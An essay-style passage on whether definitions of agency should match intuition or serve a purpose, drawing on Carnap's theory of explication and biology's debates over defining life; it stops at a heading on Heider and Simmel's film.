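# Should a definition of agency match intuition or draw useful distinctions?

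## What a definition of agency can be judged by

Agency is the property of being an agent, something that acts rather than only being acted on. Philosophers have discussed the idea since Aristotle, and psychologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and other social scientists now use it too. They disagree about what counts as an agent, with some reserving the word for beings that form intentions and others applying it to bacteria. They also disagree, often without saying so, about how to choose between definitions. One can check a definition against cases people already feel sure about, or ask what it helps people explain, predict or decide.

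Definitions of agency differ on whether a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent. The robot crosses a floor, backs away from a table leg and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense of the word, in which anything that enters into a causal relation acts on something else, so both the robot and the table leg are agents. Most philosophers use the word for a being that can act intentionally, and on the dominant theory this requires beliefs, desires or intentions that cause the being's movements. Whether the robot qualifies then depends on what it takes to have a belief. If it is enough that people can predict the machine well by treating it as having beliefs and desires, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds, nothing obvious rules the robot out. If it must also have internal states that really represent the floor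 and the charger, its status is unclear. The robot does not meet the definition of "minimal agency" that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 with simple organisms in mind, because it does not sustain itself by metabolism.

Part of this dispute is about the machine. Taking it apart would show whether it stores a map of the flat, which would bear on some of the verdicts. But two people who knew every line of its code and every reading of its sensors could still disagree about whether it is an agent. No further fact about the machine would settle this, because they disagree about what the word should pick out. They may want the word for different purposes, as would an engineer who has to predict where the machine will go next and a lawyer who wants to know who is answerable for a broken vase.

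### Kinds of definition, and how each can fail

In its strictest form, a definition of agency gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if every agent meets it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if everything that meets them all is an agent. The things a definition covers are its extension. Critics usually attack a strict definition with a counterexample, which is a case it classifies wrongly. If the definition excludes something that is plainly an agent, it is under-inclusive, and at least one of its conditions is not necessary. It is over-inclusive if it covers something that is plainly not an agent, in which case its conditions are not sufficient.

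A counterexample to a definition can be imaginary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes definitions that have no actual counterexamples from those that have no possible ones. "The first President of the United States" applies only to George Washington, but somebody else could have held the office first, so as a definition of George Washington the phrase has possible counterexamples but no actual ones. Philosophers usually require that a definition have no possible counterexamples, which is why their discussions of agency include so many imaginary people and machines.

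Whether a mismatch with ordinary usage counts against a definition depends on the kind of definition. A lexical definition reports how a community already uses a term. According to the reference site Philosophy Pages, it is more or less correct depending on how accurately it captures that usage, so a mismatch counts against it. The same goes for most philosophical definitions of words like "know" and "free", which go deeper than a dictionary but are still meant to capture what people already mean. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning instead of reporting one. If someone stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), nobody can find a raimex that is not rational. The worst a critic can say is that the word is useless, or that it will mislead people who knew it in an older sense.

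An explicative definition, or explication, falls between these. Its author keeps some central uses of an existing term and stipulates the rest. For example, set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. They need ordered pairs to satisfy only one principle, that ⟨x, y⟩ and ⟨u, v⟩ are identical exactly when x = u and y = v, and this definition satisfies it. The definition also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary idea of a pair, but mathematicians don't consider this a reason to abandon it.

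A definition of agency can be judged by how well it fits intuition or by how useful it is. To judge fit, we compare what the definition counts as an agent with what people intuitively count as one. It should include humans, exclude rocks, and match whatever people are inclined to say about thermostats. To judge usefulness, we name a purpose and check whether the distinction serves it. People already write definitions with different aims. A commission that defines a border wants precision, a court that defines "person" wants fairness, and a mathematician who defines "group" wants a concept from which a great deal follows. It would be strange if a definition of "agent" had to serve the same aim in every setting.

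Supporters of each standard tend to overlook a weakness in it. Judging a definition by its fit with intuition assumes that intuitions are reasonably stable and widely shared. *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus, 2011) cites work against this assumption, from experimental philosophy and elsewhere, which finds that intuitions differ among philosophers and across cultures and respond to irrelevant factors. Judging a definition by its usefulness can protect it too well from criticism. An author who answers every awkward case with "it is useful for my purposes" must also state the purpose and give some way to tell whether the definition serves it, or the answer is empty.

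### Carnap's four requirements

The fullest account of how to judge an explication comes from Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, who set it out in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). An explication, for Carnap, replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one, and the new concept should meet four requirements to a sufficient degree:

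- Similarity: in most cases in which people have used the old concept, they can use the new one.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern the use of the new concept and tie it to a system of other concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept allows many general statements, which means empirical laws in the sciences and theorems in logic and mathematics.
- Simplicity: the rules for the concept, and the laws in which it figures, are as simple as the other requirements permit.

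Carnap's stock example is "fish". The everyday concept once meant, roughly, an animal that lives in water, and it included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap calls *Piscis*, meaning a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life. They did so because animals that live in water have few other properties in common, whereas animals that meet the longer description have many, so a zoologist can say far more that is true of all *Pisces* than of all fish in the old sense. The new concept excludes whales, which were clear cases of fish, and by the standard of fit this is a counterexample. Carnap accepts it, since similarity allows for "considerable differences" where the gain in fruitfulness is large. Justus notes that the example has aged, because biologists now exclude mammals chiefly on grounds of descent rather than resemblance. The zoologists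 also did not show that everyone else had been making a mistake. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, remarks that the old concept suits fishmongers perfectly well.

The four requirements do not carry equal weight. On the usual reading of Carnap, once a candidate is similar enough to count as an explication, fruitfulness matters more than similarity, and simplicity only breaks ties. Several explications of one concept can therefore be acceptable. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, goes further and claims that a concept has no correct explication, only better and worse ones for a purpose.

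Naturalists, for example, long spoke of a "balance of nature", and Justus describes two exact concepts of ecological stability that ecologists have since built. The first comes from dynamical systems theory. A community at equilibrium is stable in this sense if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a community pushed less than δ away from the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. The second, which the ecologist David Tilman introduced in 1999, is the community's expected total biomass divided by the standard deviation of that total. This number is higher when the biomass fluctuates less relative to its expected size.

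A modeller can prove theorems with the concept of stability from dynamical systems, but a field ecologist can hardly test it, because "ever after" requires endless observation. Tilman's measure needs only records of biomass over a period. A community with a perfectly stable equilibrium might still score badly on it if storms and droughts keep disturbing the community. It would be odd to insist that only one of the two is what "stability" really means, and there is no obvious reason to treat "agency" differently.

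Two of Carnap's requirements, fruitfulness and similarity, are less precise than they look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* points out that Carnap never explained how to count general statements, although trivial variations can multiply any one of them without limit. Fruitfulness is therefore a matter of judgement, and a claim that a definition of agency is fruitful needs examples to back it. Similarity is even harder to pin down. If it means overlap between the cases that the old and new concepts cover, it is a weaker form of the standard of fit. But Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, follows Brun in reading it as the ability to serve the old concept's function. A logician can explicate a proposition as a set of possible worlds without believing that propositions were ever such sets, because the set serves the same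 function in that context. If that reading is right, similarity also belongs to the standard of use, and a definition of agency that misclassifies a few cases loses nothing unless somebody relied on the concept to classify them.

### Has the subject changed?

The best-known objection to all this is P. F. Strawson's. In a 1963 essay, he complained that offering scientific concepts to someone puzzled by everyday ones changes the subject. He called it "utterly irrelevant", like handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

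Pinder reconstructs a stronger version of this argument. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems no reason to say that only one of them is wrong. So the plate appears to be neither warm nor cold nor anything of the kind, which is hard to believe. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "temperature", as physicists do, the puzzle vanishes, because we can use a thermometer to show that either of them is mistaken. But this doesn't explain why the original reasoning looked sound. "Warm" seems to describe both a property of the plate and a sensation, and the puzzle came from combining the two, whereas "temperature" describes only the property. When scientists narrow a concept to make it fruitful, they tend to remove the very features that caused the puzzle.

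Carnap answered by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes, and a scientific concept to a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices. A bacteriologist who uses a microtome, he argued, isn't dodging the problem of how to use a pocketknife. But the philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, while Strawson's puzzled person does have a question about ordinary concepts. Carnap also held that many such puzzles come from loose wording and deserve to disappear. That may be true of some puzzles, but it has to be shown for each one.

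Maher also had a better reply. If we can't tell whether a claim is true while it contains a vague concept, we can replace that concept with an exact one and settle the new claim. If the substitute has matched the original well elsewhere, the result is evidence about the original claim, and we can often translate the proof back into ordinary terms to see whether it still convinces. This shows that explication can help us understand the old concept. Pinder adds that it works only while the old concept remains in use alongside the new one, so it doesn't answer Strawson's complaint about outright replacement.

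On this view, a definition should be judged by the question the person was asking. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Strawson's objection does not apply here, because the astronomers wanted a principled way to classify bodies and were not trying to explain why anyone finds planethood puzzling. People ask both kinds of question about agency. A definition that sorts systems by their feedback loops will not help someone who cannot see how a creature made of cells and chemistry could be the author of its own actions, but it might be exactly what a biologist wants for working out which systems will find a way round an obstacle.

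### Concepts as tools and concepts as guesses

Since about 2018, the wider activity has been called conceptual engineering. In *O „inżynieryjnym” podejściu Rudolfa Carnapa do filozofii*, Kosecki (2024) describes its practitioners as starting from the thought that everyday or scientific concepts may turn out to be defective, and should then be revised, replaced or dropped. Brun uses "conceptual re-engineering" for any method that introduces a concept both similar to an existing one and useful for a given purpose, and treats explication as the branch with theoretical purposes. A regulator who rewrites "agent" so that inspectors can apply it is also re-engineering the concept, but Carnap's demand for general laws would be the wrong test of the result.

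Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues in *Where to Draw the Boundary?* that the facts limit which concepts are useful, even once their purpose is fixed. Things come in clusters, whose members resemble one another in many respects and sometimes share a cause, and a good category follows a cluster. He illustrates this with an invented word, "electromugnetism", which covers lightning, compasses and Franz Mesmer's "animal magnetism" (now known as hypnosis) but leaves out light. The definition is clear, and it could have matched the intuitions of an educated person of Mesmer's day. But anyone who tried to learn how electromugnetism works would fail, because the category includes things that have no common explanation and omits light, which belongs with lightning and compasses.

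A critic can therefore accept a definition's list of cases but reject its account of what they share, or reject the list itself. Dolphins, for example, were once listed as fish but were later taken off the list. On this view, intuitive judgements about agents are early guesses about which things form a cluster. They deserve some weight, because people often sense that things belong together long before they can say why, but later discoveries can overturn them. This position is milder than either standard alone, and it explains why a single counterintuitive result is a reason to doubt a definition but not always a reason to reject it.

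In the comments beneath the essay, one reader wrote that nobody can judge whether a definition is useful without saying what it should be useful for. Another teasingly asked for a word for red flowers, since reality has natural divisions along many dimensions. They have a point. The cluster that supports the most inferences is the natural choice for someone who wants to explain and predict, which is the purpose Yudkowsky has in mind and what Carnap meant by fruitfulness. That cluster may be irrelevant to a fishmonger, and no fact about clusters makes it wrong for the fishmonger to group things differently.

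### People or insects as the model

Most philosophers of action begin with people. The standard conception of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, goes back in its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. It explains action through intentional action, and ties intentional action closely to acting for a reason. Someone who unintentionally alerts a burglar by turning on a light has still acted, because they turned on the light intentionally and the two are the same event. The standard theory, which not everyone who accepts the conception holds, adds that a movement is an intentional action because the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, caused it in the right way.

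The words "in the right way" were added because of a counterexample. Davidson imagined a climber who holds another man on a rope and intends to rid himself of the weight by loosening his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hand loosens. An intention that would have made sense of the action has caused the intended movement, yet the climber has not done anything. Causation by a suitable mental state is therefore not sufficient for action, and defenders of the theory have since tried to specify which causal routes count. Fit with intuition is a fully appropriate standard here, because the theory is meant to explain what it is for a person to act, and nearly everyone agrees that the climber did not.

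Simple organisms raise the opposite worry, that the theory's conditions are not necessary for agency. Beliefs, desires and intentions are usually taken to be representations, states with a content that can be true or false, satisfied or unsatisfied. Davidson thought that having them requires language, which would make humans the only agents. Others attribute them to animals when doing so best explains the animals' behaviour, though the philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which involves no representation, sometimes explains the behaviour as well as a desire would. If some creatures act without representing anything, the standard theory is too narrow as an account of all agency. Its defenders can reasonably reply that it was meant to cover only intentional agency and that simpler kinds may also exist, but they then give up the claim to have defined agency in general.

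In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), Don Ross argued that philosophers should stop treating emotionally and cognitively competent adults as the prototype of an agent. Given the behavioural sciences, he held, we apply the concept more consistently if we take simple goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects, as the prototype. On this view, people are agents "by extension", in the same sense as countries or corporations.

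Under Ross's proposal, everyone who previously counted as an agent still does, but a doubtful case has to resemble the clear ones in a different respect.

| System | Standard theory, if mental states must be real representations | Prototype in *Why people are atypical agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | The model case | An agent by extension |
| Insect | An agent only if it has states such as beliefs and desires | The model case |
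| Corporation | An agent only if a group can have such states | An agent by extension |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | An agent only if its internal states represent things in the required way | Appears to qualify, if its cleaning and docking count as goal-directed |

The objection that an ant cannot be a better example of an agent than a grown woman judges Ross's proposal by its fit with intuition, but Ross defended it on other grounds. A stronger challenge would be to ask whether scientists who start with the insect reach generalisations that also hold for people and firms. There is reason to doubt this for part of the human case. People deliberate about the distant future and keep to plans for years, and philosophers have found this hard to explain without mental representations. Anyone who studies such planning will need a further concept, whichever creature the first was modelled on.

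## Life: how biology's search for a definition fared

Biologists have long had the same problem defining life. Aristotle characterised living things by self-nourishment, growth and decay, and *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135 definitions from 1855 onwards. None has won general agreement. In *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, Machery (2012) compares the search for a definition to the history of conceptual analysis in philosophy, in which people have repeatedly proposed definitions and others have found counterexamples.

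### Fire, crystals, mules and viruses

Much of the debate concerns three kinds of definition. A metabolic definition counts something as alive if it takes in matter and energy and uses them to maintain itself. A thermodynamic definition, inspired by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's 1944 book *What Is Life?*, counts anything that builds or maintains its own order by creating disorder in its surroundings. An evolutionary definition counts anything that reproduces and passes on variations, so that natural selection can act on it.

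Metabolic and thermodynamic definitions of life both include things that are not alive. A candle flame takes in wax vapour and oxygen, gives off waste, and keeps its shape although the molecules in it change constantly. The biologist John Maynard Smith raised flames and vortices as a problem for any definition that relies on metabolism alone. Crystals are a similar problem for thermodynamic definitions. As a crystal grows, loose molecules settle into a regular lattice and give off heat, so the crystal gains order while its surroundings lose it.

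Evolutionary definitions of life are too narrow because they exclude the mule. A mule eats, grows and heals, but it is normally sterile, so it has no offspring to inherit its traits. Defenders can answer that only populations evolve, so a single horse doesn't evolve either. The philosopher Emily Parke, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* summarises, notes that some definitions apply first to collectives and only derivatively to individuals. On that reading, a mule could count as alive because it comes from lineages that evolve, but the definition would no longer identify anything about the mule itself that makes it alive.

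Viruses are harder to use as counterexamples to a definition of life, because both sides must already agree on a counterexample and biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive. A virus carries genes, mutates and evolves, but it has no metabolism of its own and can copy itself only inside a host cell. Metabolic definitions therefore exclude viruses and evolutionary ones include them, and neither result is clearly a mistake.

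The best-known definition of life, from a panel NASA organised in 1992, is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The word "chemical" excludes computer programs such as those in Thomas Ray's Tierra project, which copy themselves with occasional changes and compete for memory. Ray considers them alive. The word "self-sustaining" is less clear, because if it excludes viruses for depending on a host, it would also exclude tapeworms.

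| Definition | Fire | Crystal | Mule | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic | Alive | Not alive | Alive | Not alive |
| Thermodynamic | Alive | Alive, at least while it grows | Alive | Unclear |
| Evolutionary, applied to individuals | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Alive |
| NASA's, applied to individuals | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Depends on the meaning of "self-sustaining" |

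Every row contains at least one answer that almost nobody accepts. Combining the definitions doesn't help much. Francis Crick required self-reproduction, evolution and metabolism together, which excludes the flame but also the mule. If any one of these properties were enough, both the mule and the flame would count as alive.

All of these objections use the standard of fit. By the standard of use, the mule hardly matters, because NASA doesn't expect to have to classify mules on Mars. Whether a spacecraft could apply the definition matters much more. Machery reports that astrobiologists have criticised evolutionary definitions on this ground, since a mission is far too short to observe evolution. The Viking landers, which NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s, looked for signs of microbial metabolism instead. NASA's definition is therefore a poor guide for a lander, whether or not it classifies mules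 correctly.

### Defining a word before there is a theory

In 2002 the philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba argued that trying to define life was misguided, because nobody can find out what life is by defining the word "life". Knuuttila and Loettgers (2017), in *What are definitions of life good for?*, describe the argument, which depends on a comparison with water. Before chemists had a theory of molecules, they could define water only by properties they could see, taste or feel. Alchemists called nitric acid "strong water" and a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid "royal water". Analysing the word "water" could not have shown whether these liquids were kinds of water. Molecular theory settled the question by showing that water consists of H₂O and that the acids do not.

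Cleland and Chyba think that biologists today, like the alchemists, lack the theory they would need to define what they study. A strict definition works for "bachelor" because human interests alone decide who counts as one. But they suspect that life is a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. Without a theory to support it, a definition of a natural kind can only record what people currently believe about it. To say what life is, biologists would need a general theory of living systems that they could test.

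Biologists also have little evidence on which to base a definition. All known life descends from a common ancestor, so they effectively have one example to study, and some features shared by all organisms may be accidents of that ancestry. Cleland fears that a definition based on this one example could cause researchers to overlook other kinds of life. She recommends that they instead use tentative criteria and look for anomalies, things that resemble known life but are neither clearly living nor clearly non-living.

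Knuuttila and Loettgers object that this puts researchers in a double bind, because they may not define life until they have a theory of it, but may not trust a theory until they have a second example of life. Cleland can reply that the search for anomalies might supply that example. She and Shelley Copley have suggested looking for it on Earth, among microbes with an unfamiliar biochemistry. The comparison with water is also imperfect, because modern definitions of life already draw on evolutionary theory and thermodynamics, whereas the old descriptions of water drew on how it looked and tasted.

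A more serious difficulty is the assumption that life is a natural kind, like gold. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, but organisms vary and evolve, and biologists have found no definition of "species" that suits all their work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher concluded that no single relation between organisms could meet every biologist's needs. If life is more like species than like gold, a mature theory might leave biologists with several useful groupings and no reason to call one of them life itself. Cleland and Chyba would still be right to warn against mistaking a definition for a discovery, but their warning doesn't apply to someone who offers a definition as a tool and is ready to drop it.

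### Machery's dilemma: the everyday concept

Machery wants scientists to give up defining life. He argues that anyone who defines it must have in mind either the folk concept, which is whatever leads ordinary people to judge that a bird is alive and a table is not, or a theoretical concept that belongs to a science, as "molecule" does. He thinks that nobody can define the folk concept, and that scientists might manage to define a theoretical one but would gain nothing by it.

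Machery thinks that people have missed this dilemma because they switch between the folk concept of life and the theoretical one. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who works on artificial life, says that science can overrule our intuitions about what is alive, but she also appeals to those intuitions when she criticises other people's definitions. Machery claims that anyone who argues by counterexample has to appeal to them. A counterexample must fall under a concept that both sides share, and since they disagree about the theoretical concept, the shared one must be the folk concept.

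A case like the mule can count against a definition of life by either standard, intuition or usefulness. A biologist who brings up the mule may mean that mules and horses have nearly the same anatomy, cells and chemistry, so a definition that separates them is useless for explaining either. This objection would work even if nobody had any intuitions about mules.

The evidence for the first half of the dilemma comes from the psychology of concepts. People might have a definition of life in their heads without being able to state it. Machery gives several reasons to doubt this:

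- Philosophers have looked for definitions of concepts such as justice and knowledge for two thousand years without agreeing on any. Jerry Fodor showed that even the verb "paint" resists definition.
- If "murder" meant "kill intentionally" plus some further conditions, people should take longer to process "murder" than "kill". Fodor and colleagues found in 1980 that they take equally long.
- People classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than untypical ones. If everyone consulted a definition, there would be no obvious reason for the difference.

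Machery also doubts that a definition nobody has in their head could still capture people's judgements. Psychologists disagree about whether people classify things by comparing them with a typical case, by recalling particular examples, by looking for the best explanation of a thing's properties, or in some other way. None of these theories implies that people treat any property as necessary. One could discard awkward judgements until a definition fitted the rest, but there would be many ways to do this and no reason to prefer any one of the resulting definitions.

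This last argument is weaker than it looks, because how people reach their judgements doesn't show whether a definition could match them. People may recognise grandmothers by their grey hair and glasses, yet "mother of a parent" covers every grandmother and nobody else. Machery would reply that in such cases we already know the definition, which we plainly don't for life. That is fair, but his case then rests mostly on the failure to find a definition so far.

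*Life's mechanism* (2020) makes a different objection, that one can define even "dog" if the definition is long enough. Such a definition excludes the grey wolf and identifies dogs with high confidence. But it relies on outside information, so it may identify dogs very well without matching how ordinary people use the word. The example is better evidence that scientists can define things than that anyone can define a folk concept.

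Hardly any of Machery's evidence concerns life itself. Beisbart and Reuter addressed this gap in *What Is the Folk Concept of Life?* with four online experiments. They first asked 102 people to name up to three features of living things. Nearly half named growth, and many named breathing, reproduction or nutrition, but only about one in ten mentioned cells or other material. They then asked a second group what percentage of species have each of ten features. About two thirds answered 100% for cells and for organic matter, but only about half did for reproduction. A third group rated how surprised they would be to learn that a species lacked each feature, and their ratings were highest for cells.

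The fourth experiment directly tested whether people consider cells, reproduction and the uptake of nutrition necessary for life. Each participant read about an entity that lacked one of these features and rated how far they agreed that it was a living being. On average, people agreed that an entity could be alive without reproducing or taking up nutrition. They were split over an entity without cells, which 52% accepted as alive and 36% rejected.

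These results support Machery's claim that the folk concept has no clear necessary conditions. They don't prove it, because each person judged only one kind of entity. If each person applied a strict definition but people disagreed about which one, the averages would look much the same.

Beisbart and Reuter think the folk concept of life is less messy than Machery suggests. On their interpretation, people recognise living things by what they do, but assume that living things also share a hidden nature that scientists can discover. If so, the standard of fit works oddly here, because a biologist who says that some living things have no cells does not contradict the folk concept. People who have that concept already expect biologists to correct them about what life consists of.

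The interpretation goes beyond the data, as Beisbart and Reuter acknowledge. They excluded about half of their recruits from the last three experiments because answers to control questions suggested that these people had misunderstood the task or did not share the scientific picture of life. When they included everyone in the analysis of the second experiment, the share who thought all species have cells fell to 52%. All participants were native English speakers. The findings may therefore describe people who accept what they learned in biology lessons better than they describe people in general.

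### Machery's dilemma: the scientific concept

The second half of the dilemma concerns definitions that scientists build for themselves. Machery first sets aside the complaint, similar to Strawson's objection to Carnap, that these scientists would be changing the subject. He says that any serious scientific definition will count dogs and plants as living and rocks and cars as non-living, and that people can put up with differences in other cases.

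Machery's main worry is that there will be too many definitions. Researchers who study the origin of life want a permissive one that covers the very simple systems they work on. Supporters of artificial life have reason to prefer a demanding one, since critics would find it hard to dismiss a program that met it. Synthetic biologists, who build new biological systems in the laboratory, can test for life by waiting to see whether their products evolve, but scientists searching for life with a space probe cannot. Each field may eventually settle on its own definition, and then nobody will be able to say which one correctly defines life.

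Machery considers several ways to choose among definitions of life. We might prefer the definition closest to the folk concept, but the definitions will differ mainly over cases that the folk concept leaves unclear. It is also hard to see why a scientist should defer to that concept. We might call something alive only if it meets all the definitions, or if it meets any of them, but either rule just adds another definition to the list. Finally, each field might use its own definition. Machery says he is sympathetic to this last idea, but he counts it as an admission that he was right.

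His prediction that the fields will not converge is plausible. Knuuttila and Loettgers find metabolism and evolution in most current definitions, but definitions with the same ingredients can still disagree about what counts as alive. A 2004 definition by Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues requires a living thing to be a self-maintaining metabolic whole, which excludes viruses. John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley describe life as something that arises when lineages collaborate in metabolism, which includes viruses because they use their hosts' metabolism.

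Machery then concludes that defining life is pointless because there will be several definitions. This is a strong argument against anyone looking for a single definition, but not against everyone who defines life. Ecologists have more than one exact concept of stability, and nobody concludes that defining them was pointless. If each field gets a definition of life that helps with its own work, then several of these projects have succeeded by the standard of usefulness.

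### What definitions do in the laboratory and the observatory

Several philosophers have asked what scientists use definitions of life for. Leonardo Bich and Sara Green argue that researchers use them operationally. Schoenmakers (2023) explains their proposal in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*. Researchers build a set of criteria into a theoretical model, and the criteria imply things they can do or observe. Some of these criteria are necessary in the ordinary sense. Others are "satisficing", meaning that meeting them is enough for the goal at hand. Someone who wants to make a cell that divides can treat growth and division as enough, without claiming that they would be enough when looking for life on another planet.

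Schoenmakers illustrates this with work at the J. Craig Venter Institute, where biologists tried to find the smallest set of genes that a cell can live on. They cut the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* from 985 genes to 473 and put it into the emptied cell of a related species, which then grew and divided. To choose which genes to remove, they had to decide what the cell must still be able to do. They required it to grow and divide in an incubator, so they could discard genes that help a wild bacterium survive drought or viruses. A group that regarded evolution as the main feature of life would have had reason to keep a different set. The biologists also learned that 79 of the genes they could not remove had no known function.

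The example shows that a choice of criteria can steer research, but it is less clear that the criteria had to define life. The biologists would have done the same experiments if they had asked only which genes this bacterium needs to grow and divide in an incubator, without using the word "life". Machery similarly wrote that scientists might be able to give up defining life without giving up any research. The word may explain why anybody cared about the answer, but that is a much smaller role than Schoenmakers gives the definition.

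Knuuttila and Loettgers agree that definitions are useful, but they doubt that the operational account covers all of them, since many people who define life don't work in laboratories. In their view, some definitions express a theory, as the two that disagree about viruses do. Others help people from different disciplines talk to each other, and NASA's is their main example. A chemist may take "self-sustaining" to refer to metabolism and a biologist may take it to include reproduction, but the vague word gives them a shared starting point. Given that purpose, it isn't a flaw in NASA's definition that it fails to settle whether a virus is alive.

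This is a reasonable defence of NASA's definition, though Knuuttila and Loettgers offer little evidence that it has improved communication. Vague words can also hide disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work which found that such confusion leads researchers to waste significant time and money.

Knuuttila and Loettgers's best case is the search for life on planets outside the solar system. Astronomers can't inspect organisms at that distance, so they assume only that living things have a metabolism and give off gases. When a planet passes in front of its star, some starlight passes through the planet's atmosphere, where gases absorb particular wavelengths. Astronomers can in principle identify oxygen or methane this way, but they then have to rule out geology and ordinary chemistry, which can produce the same gases. Knuuttila and Loettgers call the assumption about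 metabolism a "diagnostic definition". They leave open whether it is really a definition, and it may not be, because a gas can be evidence of life without being part of what makes something alive. But it is the only definition they discuss that scientists use to look for life beyond Earth.

Alba Amilburu, Álvaro Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo have objected that all these replies give up too much. If definitions are only tools, they say, nobody can explain how better definitions bring biologists closer to knowing what life is. Schoenmakers answers that a definition contributes to progress when it helps people predict or control things, whether or not it is true. He admits that this will not satisfy those who think there is a final definition.

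He also gives an example of the harm that a single fixed idea can do. In the late nineteenth century, bacteriologists adopted the rule that the cause of an infectious disease must be something they could isolate and grow in a pure culture. Viruses fail this test because they multiply only in host cells. Schoenmakers thinks the rule helps to explain why virology developed so slowly, although viruses were also too small to see with the microscopes of the time. The rule was a test for causes of disease, not a definition of life. Still, viruses were a stronger counterexample to it than mules are to NASA's definition, because they showed that the rule failed at its intended purpose.

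### Sixty-eight experts and three language models

In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) tried to map the disagreement instead of settling it. They asked researchers whose published work bears on the nature of life to define it in no more than three sentences, or to argue that nobody can, and analysed 68 answers. The respondents worked in biology, physics, computer science and engineering, in 14 countries, though 41 were in the United States. None knew what the others had written.

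Bender and colleagues then had three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) compare all 2,278 pairs of definitions, scoring each pair from −1 for disagreement to 1 for close agreement. They averaged the three sets of scores, grouped the definitions by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, and had language models write a consensus definition for each group. They also plotted the definitions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The map showed a continuous spread of themes with no sharp divisions. They conclude from this that scientists should stop treating life as a yes-or-no question of classification and should see the definitions as different perspectives within one conceptual space.

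The conclusion goes further than the method allows. Scoring any set of texts for similarity and plotting the scores will produce a single space. A smooth spread of opinions also doesn't show that life itself comes in degrees. And the models compared what the definitions say, not which things they cover. Two definitions could sound alike but disagree about whether viruses are alive, or use different vocabulary but cover the same things.

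The respondents can be grouped in more than one way. In one supplement to the *Biological Theory* version, *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2026) places the respondent Chris Adami with two other people under "Self-Replicating Systems". In another supplement, he is one of nine people under "Informational Emergence", along with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an author of the study. Averaging three models can cancel out the quirks of any one of them, but not a bias that they share.

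Even a perfect map of expert opinion would not show which definitions are good. Someone would have to test them on cases or try them in research to find out. The answers themselves may prove more useful than the groups, and anyone can read them in *What is Life?* (2026), a special issue of the journal *Organisms* that prints the exchange in full.

### From life to agency

Much of this carries over to agency. The thermostat is a borderline case of agency, as the virus is of life, so a critic can't refute a definition of agency just by pointing out what it implies about thermostats. Definitions of agency also serve competing purposes, probably more so than definitions of life, since lawyers and economists need a concept of agency as well as biologists and engineers. Some researchers think of life as a continuum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a bacterium, a dog and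 a person may likewise differ in how much agency they have. If so, any yes-or-no definition has to set a cutoff, and the cases just above and below it will look much alike.

Because all known organisms are related, they have cells, genes and much of their chemistry in common, so anyone who learns that something is alive can infer a lot about it, even without a definition of life. Insects, corporations and robots did not inherit their agency from a common source, if they have it at all. Knowing that something is an agent may therefore tell us much less about it than knowing that it is alive, although the science writer Philip Ball thinks agency is easier to define than life. But people who study agency may have several independent examples to compare, while biologists have only one. People disagree about whether corporations and robots are agents, so nobody can count the examples before adopting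 a definition.

Beisbart and Reuter suspect that biology has shaped the everyday concept of life, but that science has probably not influenced concepts such as intention. If agency is like intention in this respect, people may be less willing to let scientists correct them about what is an agent than about what is alive.

"Agent" also suggests responsibility in a way that "alive" does not. Life has moral importance too, and Machery mentions the debate over whether every living thing has rights, but nobody blames a fungus for damaging a wall just because it is alive. If a biologist calls a bacterium an agent, some readers will wrongly think the biologist means it is responsible for what it does. By the standard of use, this is a reason to be careful with very broad definitions of agency. It matters much more in a court deciding who pays for a broken vase than in a microbiology laboratory.

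## Moving triangles: what people intuitively take to be agents

Judging a definition of agency by how well it matches intuition relies on people sharing those intuitions. Psychologists have studied intuitions about agency since the 1940s, though they have rarely asked people outright which things are agents. More often they show people moving shapes, boxes or furry objects, and record how adults describe them or how long infants look at them.

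### Heider and Simmel's film

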